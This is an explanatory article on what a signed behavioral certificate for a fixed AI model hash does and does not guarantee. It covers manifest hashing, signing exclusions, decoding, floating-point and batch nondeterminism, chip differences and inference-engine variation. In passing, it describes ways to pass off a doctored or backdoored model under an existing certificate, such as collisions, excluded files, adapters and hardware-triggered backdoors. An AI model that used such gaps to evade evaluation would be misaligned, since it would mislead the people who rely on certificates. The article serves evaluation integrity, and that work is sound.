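# What a behavioral certificate for a fixed model hash guarantees

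## What does a behavioral certificate for a model hash say?

A behavioral certificate is a signed statement that the AI model with a given hash met a stated behavioral criterion in a stated set of tests. The hash is a short string of characters computed from the model's files. It identifies the model because anyone with a copy of the files can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one in the certificate. The criterion might be that the model refuses to help with certain crimes, reaches some score on a set of exam questions, or keeps private data private.

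No standard defines the term "behavioral certificate", but its parts already exist. Security auditors tie their findings to hashes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives the example of a firmware audit, which refers to the hash of the exact program that the auditors examined. For AI models, the nearest counterpart is in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI. It describes signed claims that a model's files have a certain hash, that the model came out of a certain training process, or that "model X has property P", where P can be a benchmark score. A behavioral certificate is a claim of the last kind in which P is a test result.

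Anyone can sign such a claim, including the company that made the model, but the word "certification" usually implies more. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, cites a definition in which an independent body certifies against criteria set beforehand. Both conditions matter because a developer could otherwise run twenty test suites, pick a criterion the model happened to meet, and sign a true statement that is of very little use.

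Suppose a tester puts a customer-service model, whose files have hash H, through 3,000 conversations in which it can look up customer records. The model never discloses another customer's data in those conversations, and the tester signs a certificate saying so. The company then plans to use the model for one million conversations a day, or 3,000 in a little over four minutes. How much the company can infer from the certificate about those million conversations depends on what the hash fixes and what it leaves open, which depends on how a model produces a reply.

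### From weights to a reply

A language model is a large mathematical function. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusted. The weights and the architecture, which is the fixed plan of operations, together determine what the function computes.

The function works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. A program called the tokenizer turns text into these numbers and back. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A decoding rule then chooses one. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, picks the token with the highest logit, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

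Most chat products sample instead. The software turns the logits zᵢ into probabilities by the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

and draws a token at random with those probabilities. T is the temperature. If three tokens are in the running with logits 2, 1 and 0, then at T = 1 their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At T = 0.5 they are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. As T approaches 0 the top token takes everything, which is why engineers call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

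The choice between greedy decoding and sampling affects what a test can reveal. Suppose that at some point in a conversation, the token that would begin a disclosure has a probability of 0.1%, and a harmless token has nearly all the rest. Greedy decoding will never pick the bad token, however often the tester repeats the conversation, while sampling will pick it about once in a thousand tries. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one unlikely draw can change the rest of the reply.

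### What the hash covers

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, cuts the file into 64-byte blocks and mixes them in order into a running state of 256 bits. The final state is the digest, which people usually write as 64 characters. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) compares the digest to a fingerprint that changes completely if even the smallest detail of the original changes.

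There are only 2²⁵⁶ possible digests and no limit to the number of possible files, so different files with the same digest must exist. A hash function is collision resistant if nobody can find such a pair in practice. If SHA-256 has no exploitable flaw, the best method is to hash file after file until two digests match, which takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3 followed by 38 zeros. A dishonest developer who wants to get a well-behaved model certified and ship a badly behaved one with the same hash would need about that many attempts to produce the pair. An outsider who wants to pass off a doctored model under an existing certificate would need around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, because the target digest is already set. Both are far out of reach, so for practical purposes matching digests mean that two files are identical bit for bit, though not that the model they contain is good.

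The signer uses a private key to sign the hash and the test results together, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed and that nobody has altered the text since. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer post-quantum standards. The US National Security Agency published an advisory the same week. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from it that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many signatures rely on, are likely broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident, because the agency's earlier guidance already called for larger keys. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a widely used open-source tool, uses a curve of this size for its example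 signing key. If Valsorda is right, an attacker might be able to forge a respected laboratory's signature on tests that the laboratory never ran, but this would not help anyone find different weights with hash H.

Whoever computes H decides which files it covers. The weight files take up most of a model's folder on disk, but the folder usually also holds the tokenizer's files, a configuration file with the architecture's dimensions, default decoding settings, and a chat template, which wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking. All of these affect the output. For example, the same weights with a different tokenizer would receive different numbers for the same sentence.

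The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a format for signing the whole folder. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer produces a manifest, which lists the files and the hash of each, and signs it. The manifest can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. CoSAI suggests hashing the manifest itself to get a single root hash for the entire model, and H is best understood as a root hash of this kind. NVIDIA has shipped every model in its NGC catalog with an OMS signature since March 2025.

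The signing tool's defaults determine what counts as "the same model." According to the documentation of Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the tool computes a SHA-256 digest for each file, skips git's housekeeping files, and reads nothing outside the model's folder. The signer can tell it to ignore further files. The documentation describes ignored files as ones that do not affect the model's behavior or will not ship with it, but the signer makes that judgment, and the code skips whatever paths it receives. If a signer excluded the file with the default decoding settings, anyone could change the model's default temperature and the signature would still be valid.

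Whoever checks the model has to use the same exclusions as the signer. IBM, which signs some of its models this way, gives users a command that lists the paths to ignore. IBM tells them to make sure, before running it, that nobody has added, removed or modified files in their copy. If a certificate gives only "SHA-256 of the model", without listing the files or exclusions, a reader can't confidently repeat even this first step.

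An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the software adds to the original ones when it loads a model. Developers use adapters to specialize a model without retraining all of it. An adapter is often stored in a separate folder, in which case a tool that checks only the original folder will report a match with H even though the model is running with different weights.

### Too strict and too loose

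As a stand-in for behavior, the hash fails in both directions.

It is too strict because it responds to changes that make no difference. Saving the weights with a new comment in the file header, splitting them into five files instead of four, or converting them to another file format gives new digests, even though the weights are unchanged.

A stranger case is the reordering of neurons. In its simplest form, a layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers u and computes h = σ(Au + a), then passes on Bh + b. Here A and B are tables of weights, a and b are lists of weights, and σ is a simple function that acts on each entry separately. Each entry of h is one neuron. Now shuffle the neurons with a permutation P: replace A by PA, a by Pa, and B by BPᵀ, where Pᵀ undoes the shuffle. The layer now computes

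BPᵀσ(PAu + Pa) + b = BPᵀPσ(Au + a) + b = Bh + b,

which is what it computed before. A layer with 4,096 neurons has 4,096! such orderings, a number with about 13,000 digits. Every one of them is the same function on paper, and practically every one gives a different hash. (On a real chip the order of additions can alter the last digits of a result, so "the same" becomes "very nearly the same".)

A hash also doesn't show how much a file has changed. A harmless re-save and a round of extra training that removes the model's caution both produce a hash with no resemblance to H. A mismatch therefore shows that the certificate does not apply as written, but it is not evidence that the model behaves differently. Sigstore's developers mention that they could later hash individual tensors, the separate tables of numbers inside a weight file. Those hashes would presumably stay the same after a re-save,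 but not after a reordering of neurons.

Strictness mostly costs money, since the owner of a re-saved model has to argue that it is equivalent to the original or pay for new tests. Looseness is worse, because nothing alerts anyone to it. The company in the example can rewrite the model's instructions, raise the temperature, connect a new database or upgrade the software that runs the model, and the files will still have hash H. Sharif similarly points out, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that existing tools sign model files at rest and do not cover a running model's outputs.

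### Five things that determine an output

It helps to write the output as a function of everything that goes into it:

y = f(w, s, e, x, r)

The weights w include any adapter. The settings s are what the operator chooses in advance: the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the conversation), the chat template, the temperature, and the available tools. The execution environment e consists of the inference engine (the program that runs the model), its libraries, the chips, and the other requests the machine is processing at the same time. The input x is the conversation itself, with any documents and tool replies. The random draw r determines which tokens sampling picks, and greedy decoding does not use it.

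The list includes e because different software and chips round numbers at different points, so the same arithmetic can give different results.

| | In the 3,000 tests | In service | Does H fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w, weights | The files the tester loaded | The files the operator loads | Yes, if the manifest covers every weight file in use |
| s, settings and prompts | The tester's choice | The operator's choice, open to change at any time | Only defaults stored in hashed files, and the operator can override those |
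| e, execution environment | The tester's machines | The operator's machines, under changing load | No |
| x, input | 3,000 conversations | A million new ones a day | No |
| r, random draw | One set of draws per conversation, or none | Fresh draws every time | No |

Besides the hash H, a good certificate records the system prompt, the temperature, the engine and its version, the chips, the full text of every conversation and the random seeds. These details make the test reproducible in principle, and a certificate without them is hard to interpret. But they do not oblige the operator to use the same settings in service, and the recorded conversations cannot cover everything future customers will send.

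The input x is also less fixed than the formula implies, because in a conversation with tools it depends partly on the model's earlier choices. When the model requests a record from a database, the reply becomes part of what it reads next. The same thing happens when a tester uses a second AI model to play the customer, because the simulated customer reacts to each answer. A small change early in the conversation can therefore alter later inputs as well as outputs.

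### Five claims

"Model H is certified not to disclose customer data" conflates at least five claims, each with different evidence. C(y) = 1 means that output y meets the criterion, and the tests are numbered from i = 1 to 3,000.

1. *Which weights did the tester run?* The claim is that the tested w came from files with hash H. Anyone with the files can check the hash, but only the tester knows that those files were the ones in the machine. CoSAI recommends verifying a model immediately before loading it, since someone could alter the files after an earlier check.

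2. *What happened in the tests?* The claim is that C(f(w, s, e, xᵢ, rᵢ)) = 1 for all 3,000 values of i. This is a statement about the past. It depends on the honesty of the tester and on the quality of the judge, human or automated, who read the transcripts. A judge who looks for full names and account numbers may miss a reply that confirms a neighbor's delivery date.

3. *Would it happen again?* Here the inputs xᵢ stay the same, while the draw r, and perhaps the environment e, is new. The claim might be that every output comes back identical, or only that every output still passes. The second is much weaker, and it is usually the one that matters to a customer.

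4. *What will happen on other inputs?* This is a claim about C(f(w, s, e, x, r)) for values of x that nobody has tried. Whatever supports it has to come from how the tester chose the 3,000 conversations and how closely they resemble the ones to come.

5. *Is the deployed model the tested one?* The claim is that w in service equals w in the tests, and, if the results are to carry over, that s and e are the same or close enough. A customer who types into a chat window sees neither the files nor the hash.

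The signer vouches for the first two. According to CoSAI, signing does not in itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A buyer receives a reliable record of who claimed what about which files. If a claim turns out to be false, the remedy in CoSAI's scheme is that people trust that signer less in future.

Ristea and Mavroudis split any claim that a system has property P into two assertions, that a particular configuration was evaluated and showed P, and that later users are interacting with that same configuration. This isolates the question of identity well, and they define a configuration broadly, to include prompts, filters, serving code and hardware as well as weights. But whether tests alone can establish P depends on what P is. Tests establish that a system passed 3,000 specific conversations, but concluding that it does not disclose customer data also requires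 an inference from tested inputs to untested ones. That inference can fail even when everyone agrees on which system is running.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss that inference at greater length in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They list three difficulties for countries that want to check evaluations of each other's models: making sure the evaluators have the correct model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the evaluations effective. They propose to address the first by establishing that the same weights and code run in the evaluation as in deployment. They warn that many important properties may be impossible to evaluate even if the identity and security problems are solved, because the science of evaluation was still at an early stage.

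One of these claims can be true when another is false. The company could serve the files with hash H on the tester's own software, and the model could still disclose a stranger's address in the first conversation that resembles none of the 3,000 tests. The company could replay all 3,000 tests and get identical outputs, but it would learn nothing new about that conversation. It could also switch to a cheaper model without telling anyone, and customers would be safe if that model happened never to disclose private information, even though the certificate doesn't cover it.

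## Do the same weights give the same output twice?

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so in the formula y = f(w, s, e, x, r) the output should depend only on the weights, the settings, the environment and the input. A tester who replays one of the 3,000 conversations at temperature 0 on an otherwise idle machine will usually get the same reply, letter for letter. On a busy server the text often changes partway through, and on another type of chip it changes in most cases. Software can prevent this, but it slows the model down, and the common inference engines leave it off by default.

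### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractions in floating point, a form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits, and round off any digits that don't fit. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, illustrates this with three significant digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which is rounded to 1250.

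Every addition rounds, so the order of the additions can change the total. The article gives an extreme case, in which 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 is lost because it is too small to change 1e20. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added. Both lines would equal 0.1 in ordinary arithmetic, where addition is associative, meaning that the grouping makes no difference, but floating-point addition is not associative. In another example from the article, a list of eight numbers that add up to zero is shuffled 10,000 times and summed after each shuffle, which produces 102 different totals.

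Language models mostly run in a coarse format called BF16, which keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one, compared with 23 in the finer FP32 format. Between 8 and 16 there are 2⁷ = 128 BF16 steps, so neighboring values are 8/128 = 0.0625 apart. Suppose a chip adds 8, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.03, and rounds to BF16 after each addition. If it adds from left to right, 8 + 0.03 rounds back to 8 every time, so the total is 8. If it adds in pairs, it computes (8 + 0.03) + (0.03 + 0.03) = 8 + 0.06, which rounds to 8.0625. Real chips usually keep the running total in a finer format and round to BF16 at the end, so a single sum rarely goes this far wrong, but a large model performs billions of additions for every token.

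### How other people's requests change the sum

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics chip (GPU). A GPU has about a hundred or more processors working in parallel, and a fast kernel keeps them all busy. The best way to divide the work among them depends on how much work there is.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) explains this with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two processors. If there is only one row, a, b, c, d, the kernel splits it between the processors. One computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the total is (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each processor can take whole rows and add them from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d for the first row. The same four numbers can therefore have different totals, like the 8 and 8.0625 above.

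On a server, the rows belong to different people's requests. Much of the time needed to generate a token goes into fetching the weights from memory, so servers process many requests together, as a batch, and use each weight for all of them. Requests join and leave the batch between one token and the next. A customer's question might share its first step with three others and its second with forty. The load on the server sets the batch size, and the batch size affects the order of addition. The customer can't see or control any of this. (Nothing leaks from one request to another here; only the rounding changes.)

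The effect is easy to reproduce. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix, then multiplied the first row alone by that same matrix. The two results for that row should have been identical, but the largest difference was about 1,669. That is small compared with the numbers being added, since each entry was a sum of 4,096 products, most of them in the hundreds of thousands.

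### From the last digit to a different text

A rounding difference changes a greedy reply only if it changes which token has the highest logit. In an invented example, the tokens "Queens" and "New" have logits of 12.40 and 12.42 before rounding. The nearest BF16 values are 12.375 and 12.4375, with a midpoint of 12.40625, so "Queens" rounds down, "New" rounds up, and greedy decoding picks "New". On the next run, a different batch size changes the logit for "Queens" to 12.41, which also rounds up, and the two tokens tie at 12.4375. The software breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as picking the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, which may be "Queens". If the logit for "New" also falls to 12.40, it rounds down to 12.375, and greedy decoding picks "Queens" without a tie.

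Once two runs have picked different tokens, they are continuing different texts, and even perfect arithmetic would not bring them back together.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with replies of 1,000 tokens. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", so most of the 80 versions must have arisen from later differences. After the company switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

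That last result also counts against an older explanation, which the article calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis. In this explanation, the many processors on a chip finish in an unpredictable order, and the chip adds their results as they arrive. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, gave a version in which the scheduling of parallel threads determines the order of the sums. This can occur. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, deliberately used a kernel that adds partial sums on arrival, and got 50 different results in 50 runs for most combinations of matrix shape and chip. But the kernels that generate text normally avoid this method. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU and got the same bits every time, even though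 the chip was still working in parallel. Both this test and the 1,000 identical texts fit the batch-invariance account but not the older one.

Near-ties like the one in the example occur in practice. Yuan and colleagues report a case where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first run's probabilities correspond to a logit gap of 0.125, which is two BF16 steps for logits between 8 and 16, or one step for logits between 16 and 32.

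How much this variation matters depends on what the certificate claims. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 grade-school math problems through a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model at three levels of server load, with greedy decoding and everything else unchanged. The text differed between loads on 790 problems (60%), but the final answer differed on only 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because some answers went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. A certified score of 94% would still hold on a rerun under these conditions. A certificate that reports no failures in 3,000 conversations is more fragile, because a single reply that changed into a failure could make it false.

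Differences between runs matter more when a model can use tools. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a support agent that, given the same customer message, might ask a clarifying question in one run, look up the account in another, and recommend escalation in a third. These are different actions, whereas replies about Feynman's birthplace can differ and still be correct.

### Does a fixed seed help when the model samples?

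With sampling, a tester can fix the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. In the simplest method, the software lays the token probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, draws a number, and picks the token whose segment contains it. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%, and a rounding difference of 0.0625 in one logit moves the boundary between them from 0.5 to 0.516. The same draw then selects a different token if it falls between those two values, which happens 1.6% of the time.

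*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the probabilities change. The researchers ran test questions in randomly composed batches of 2 to 16, using four models on three types of NVIDIA chip and one from Huawei. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed significantly, while those near 0 and 1 changed much less. The formula for turning logits into probabilities predicts this, since a small logit change δ shifts a probability p by roughly p(1 − p)δ.

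The disclosure token from the earlier example had a probability of 0.1%. A logit change of 0.0625 would raise that to only about 0.106%. Under greedy decoding, the token's logit would trail the harmless token's by 6.9, or about 110 BF16 steps, so rounding at that point would not select it. Rounding is more worrying if it changes a harmless token twenty tokens earlier, because the conversation can then reach a context where the disclosure token is much more likely.

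### Other chips, and more of them

Everything so far can happen on one machine. Moving to another type of chip changes the rounding even if the model handles one request at a time. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, took a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01 and computed the sum of their squares, known as the squared Frobenius norm. The exact answer is 1. Two generations of NVIDIA chip gave

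A100: 0.9999999403953552

H100: 0.9999990463256836

Möller and colleagues conclude that one set of weights is in practice a family of very similar functions, one for each kind of hardware. The hash H identifies the whole family, but the 3,000 tests examined only the function that ran on the tester's machines. Möller and colleagues experimented on image classifiers, which make one decision per picture, and they note that such small deviations rarely change the result unless someone has tampered with the model. A language model makes a new decision at every token, so it has far more chances to encounter a near-tie.

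The same weights can give different outputs on different chips for several reasons. Software libraries select different kernels for different chips. Chips also have different numbers of processors, so a kernel designed to use all of them may split a sum differently on each chip. Tensor cores, the units that do most of the matrix arithmetic, round their internal sums in ways that NVIDIA doesn't document and that vary between generations.

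The number of GPUs can also affect the output. When an operator spreads a model over several GPUs, each one computes part of a sum and the system combines the parts, so going from two GPUs to four regroups the additions.

Yuan and colleagues varied all of this together. They ran four models under 12 setups, combining two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32), with greedy decoding throughout. Accuracy varied most for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems. In BF16, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 setups was 9.15 percentage points, which means the best and worst setups differed by at least 17 points. The standard deviation of its answer length on a given problem averaged about 9,190 tokens.

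AIME's small size inflates the variation in accuracy, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 math problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points. Two models that answer without long reasoning varied on AIME by 1.7 and 1.9 points in accuracy and by 211 and 119 tokens in answer length. Still, if a tester reports one greedy run of a reasoning model on 30 problems, another laboratory may get a very different score with the same weights.

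Numerical precision accounted for most of the variation. On the 500 problems, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Full FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication.

Cooper and colleagues worked out why longer answers diverge more often. They compared three chip types, the A100, L40S and H100, and recorded the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million token positions. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, so most tokens are in no danger. About 1% of positions were within 0.1 of a tie, though, and in that range the share of positions with a gap below x was roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. Switching chips in BF16 typically shifted the gap by 0.063. A shift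 matters only if it is larger than the gap and points in the right direction, so the chance of a flip at any one token is about

p ≈ ½ × ρ × 0.063

or 0.3% for ρ = 0.1. The chance that a reply of L tokens forks somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)^L. That comes to 61% for a 300-token customer-service reply and practically 100% for 3,000 tokens of reasoning. These are rough numbers, but the full version of the calculation, which uses the whole range of measured shifts, came reasonably close to the observed rates. (Its predictions were typically about one and a half times too high.) In the actual runs, between 31% and 100% of problems gave different text on at least two of the three chips, depending on the model and the test.

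Extra precision alone reduces flips but doesn't eliminate them, because the number of flips is proportional to the size of the rounding errors. Errors a tenth of the size still cause a tenth as many flips. With LayerCast, up to 0.5% of problems still diverged across chips.

### Kernels that always add in the same order

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for a given request in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch. Only operations that add up many numbers need changing. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab compiled one way of dividing the work and used it for every batch size. This was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library.

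Attention, which lets a model use earlier tokens, is harder. It adds up contributions from all of them, and kernels usually split a long sum into however many equal parts will fill the chip. With 1,000 earlier tokens and four parts, each part covers 250. When the batch changes, the number of parts may change too. The company solved this by fixing the size of the parts instead of their number, so 1,000 tokens always split into 256, 256, 256 and 232.

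Making outputs repeatable slows inference, by amounts that have varied widely between tests. In Thinking Machines Lab's trial, 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for the SGLang engine, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' 42-second version. Later tests on larger models found worse slowdowns. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut tokens served per second by up to 74%. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in deterministic modes of two popular engines took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Some of the highest ratios came from overloaded servers, where a slower engine causes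 requests to queue and the delays compound.

Three groups have tried to get repeatability more cheaply, and all of them keep the fast kernels:

- Zhao and colleagues control the batch. Their system reads each new prompt on its own, then pads the batch with dummy entries to a constant size while it generates, so the kernels always see the same shape. In one test, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with padding.
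- Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, let the engine generate quickly, recheck the tokens under a fixed order of addition, and roll back any that differ. Only the requests that need repeatability go through the check, so the cost grows with their share of the traffic.
- Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are batch-invariant already, and that variation creeps in when the engine switches between them as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the values that control this selection before the server starts. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings.

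Detent has the best figures so far, but its outputs match only when the model, deployment and fixed values are the same. Retuning it for new traffic may change the text, so a tester who wants others to be able to repeat the results would have to record the fixed values, the chip and the engine version.

None of these methods makes an A100 and an H100 produce the same output. Cooper and colleagues addressed that problem in September 2026 with a set of kernels called ReproFuse. These load the weights in BF16 and convert them to FP32 inside the processor. Instead of the tensor cores, they use a basic multiply-and-add instruction whose result an international standard specifies to the last bit. The order of addition depends only on the dimensions of the matrices. The kernels also skip autotuning, in which software times several ways of doing the work on the local chip and keeps the fastest. When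 Cooper and colleagues ran an autotuner on their three chips, it chose the same option on all three in only 3 of 9 cases, and on one chip, repeating the same search gave a different choice.

Cooper and colleagues found that with ReproFuse, the matrix multiplications they checked were bit-for-bit identical on all three chips. Full replies matched across chips in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one problem (0.08%) diverged, at a single token where two logits were exactly tied on the H100. They traced this to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't replace. The final answer to that problem was the same on all three chips.

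ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, its natural competitor. But its matrix multiplications typically took 2.4 times as long as with ordinary tensor-core arithmetic when generating text, and 5.6 times as long when processing a prompt. The tests covered only models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, each on a single NVIDIA GPU, so it is an open question whether the method also works for large models on many chips or on other manufacturers' hardware.

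### What the engines offer

Two widely used open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its mode as a beta feature. It runs on NVIDIA GPUs from the A100 generation onward, on several AMD Instinct chips, and on Intel's accelerators with a particular attention kernel. The developers list the models on which they have verified it and warn that others may or may not work. The *Batch Invariance* edition for Huawei's Ascend chips covers two product lines and requires a custom library.

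SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar switch, with a choice of attention kernels. FlashInfer, a common one, can't reuse stored results from earlier prompts in this mode. For sampling, SGLang uses a seed of 42 unless the request supplies another, and the documentation says the same seed will produce the same response. But Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs changed in all 20 of their tests in which another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule.

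*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both engines on one H200 chip, comparing complete sets of logits bit for bit, which is stricter than comparing text. The first test changed the batch. The second checked whether the model computes the same logits after generating a passage one token at a time as it does after reading that passage all at once as part of a prompt. The second situation comes up in any long conversation, because an engine that has discarded its stored results must reread the earlier replies.

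| Engine and mode (attention kernel) | Llama 3.1 8B: batch | Llama 3.1 8B: generated vs. read | Gemma 3 4B: batch | Gemma 3 4B: generated vs. read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, standard (FA3) | 177 of 296 | 53 of 384 | 70 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant (FA3) | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant (Triton) | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 242 of 296 | 192 of 384 |
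| SGLang, standard (FA3) | 156 of 296 | 59 of 384 | 81 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, deterministic (FA3) | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 206 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| SGLang, deterministic (Triton) | 296 of 296 | 3 of 384 | 256 of 296 | 3 of 384 |

Three of the four deterministic configurations matched every time on Llama, but none did on Gemma. vLLM's developers don't list Gemma 3 as a verified model, so this doesn't contradict their documentation, but a tester who turned the mode on and assumed it worked would have been wrong. Part of the cause was that some of Gemma's attention layers use only a recent window of text. One kernel's method of handling that window depended on the longest conversation in the batch, so other people's requests could again affect the calculation.

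Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, and used proof-checking software to verify that scheduling and stored results cannot alter a request's logits. The proof assumes, among other things, that the compiler and the chip work correctly. Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than either engine's standard mode. They note that a deterministic engine isn't necessarily correct, since one that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition of determinism.

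In vLLM and SGLang, whoever starts the server decides whether to turn the mode on. The tester in the example can turn it on for the test machines, but a customer who reaches the model through a website has no control over the setting and no direct way to tell whether the company turned it on.

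## What changes when the software around the weights changes?

A company that certifies a model in January will probably run it on different software by June. Inference engine developers often release new versions, NVIDIA revises its libraries and drivers, and an engineer may switch engines to save money. None of this changes the model's files, so the hash is still H. Most such changes alter the wording of some replies but leave test scores about the same. The largest shifts researchers have measured came mainly from differences between engines' default settings, which the operator may not know about.

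### What the vendors promise

Many inference engines build on PyTorch, a library for programming neural networks. Its documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) offers no guarantee of identical results across platforms, releases, or even individual commits, which are single edits to the source code. Results on a CPU and a GPU may differ even with the same seed. PyTorch also includes several implementations of attention, and the developers don't promise that their outputs will match bit for bit on the same inputs.

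NVIDIA makes a more specific promise about cuBLAS, its library for matrix multiplication. An old thread on its developer forum, *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, quotes the documentation. Within one version of CUDA, NVIDIA's toolkit for programming its chips, every routine gives the same bits on every run if the GPUs have the same architecture and the same number of processors. Across versions, "bit-wise reproducibility is not guaranteed", because the implementation may change. For a related library, NVIDIA warns that the same function with the same inputs may give different bits on different GPU architectures.

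These terms apply to one operation on fixed inputs. They are compatible with the batch effects described earlier, because a larger batch gives the matrix multiplication a different input. They also don't limit how far two versions may differ.

Programmers who use version 3.1 of NVIDIA's core compute libraries can now request sums that are identical on different GPUs, which takes 20% to 30% longer for large problems on an H200 chip. But this covers only one operation, and an engine's developers would need something similar for every other operation that adds up numbers.

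### One model on six engines

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) measured how much the choice of engine matters. They ran five open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, and used Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. The four benchmarks covered grade-school math (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), short factual questions (SimpleQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench). To isolate the effect of the engine, they used greedy decoding, 16-bit weights and a single H100 chip, and ran one request at a time. They also applied the chat template themselves so that the engines would not apply their own.

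The table gives the accuracy of four of the models on GSM8K, in percent. "DeepSeek 7B" is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by further training a Qwen model.

| Engine | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 90.83 | 91.74 | 84.23 | 78.47 |
| llama.cpp | 90.45 | 91.74 | 84.15 | 78.24 |
| LMDeploy | 90.45 | 91.79 | 84.53 | 73.54 |
| Ollama | 90.75 | 91.81 | 74.30 | 61.87 |
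| SGLang | 90.45 | 91.74 | 84.23 | 78.24 |
| vLLM | 90.47 | 91.72 | 83.85 | 78.32 |

The DeepSeek model's best and worst scores differ by 16.6 points, while Qwen3 30B's differ by 0.09. The fifth model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons at length, varied by 0.38 points, so lengthy reasoning doesn't by itself make a score depend on the engine.

The change in a model's score understates how many of its answers changed. On Ollama, the DeepSeek model gave a different final answer from the reference on 27.37% of the GSM8K problems, or about 361 of 1,319. The drop in accuracy accounts for 219 of these. The rest were wrong answers replaced by other wrong answers, or gains and losses that canceled out.

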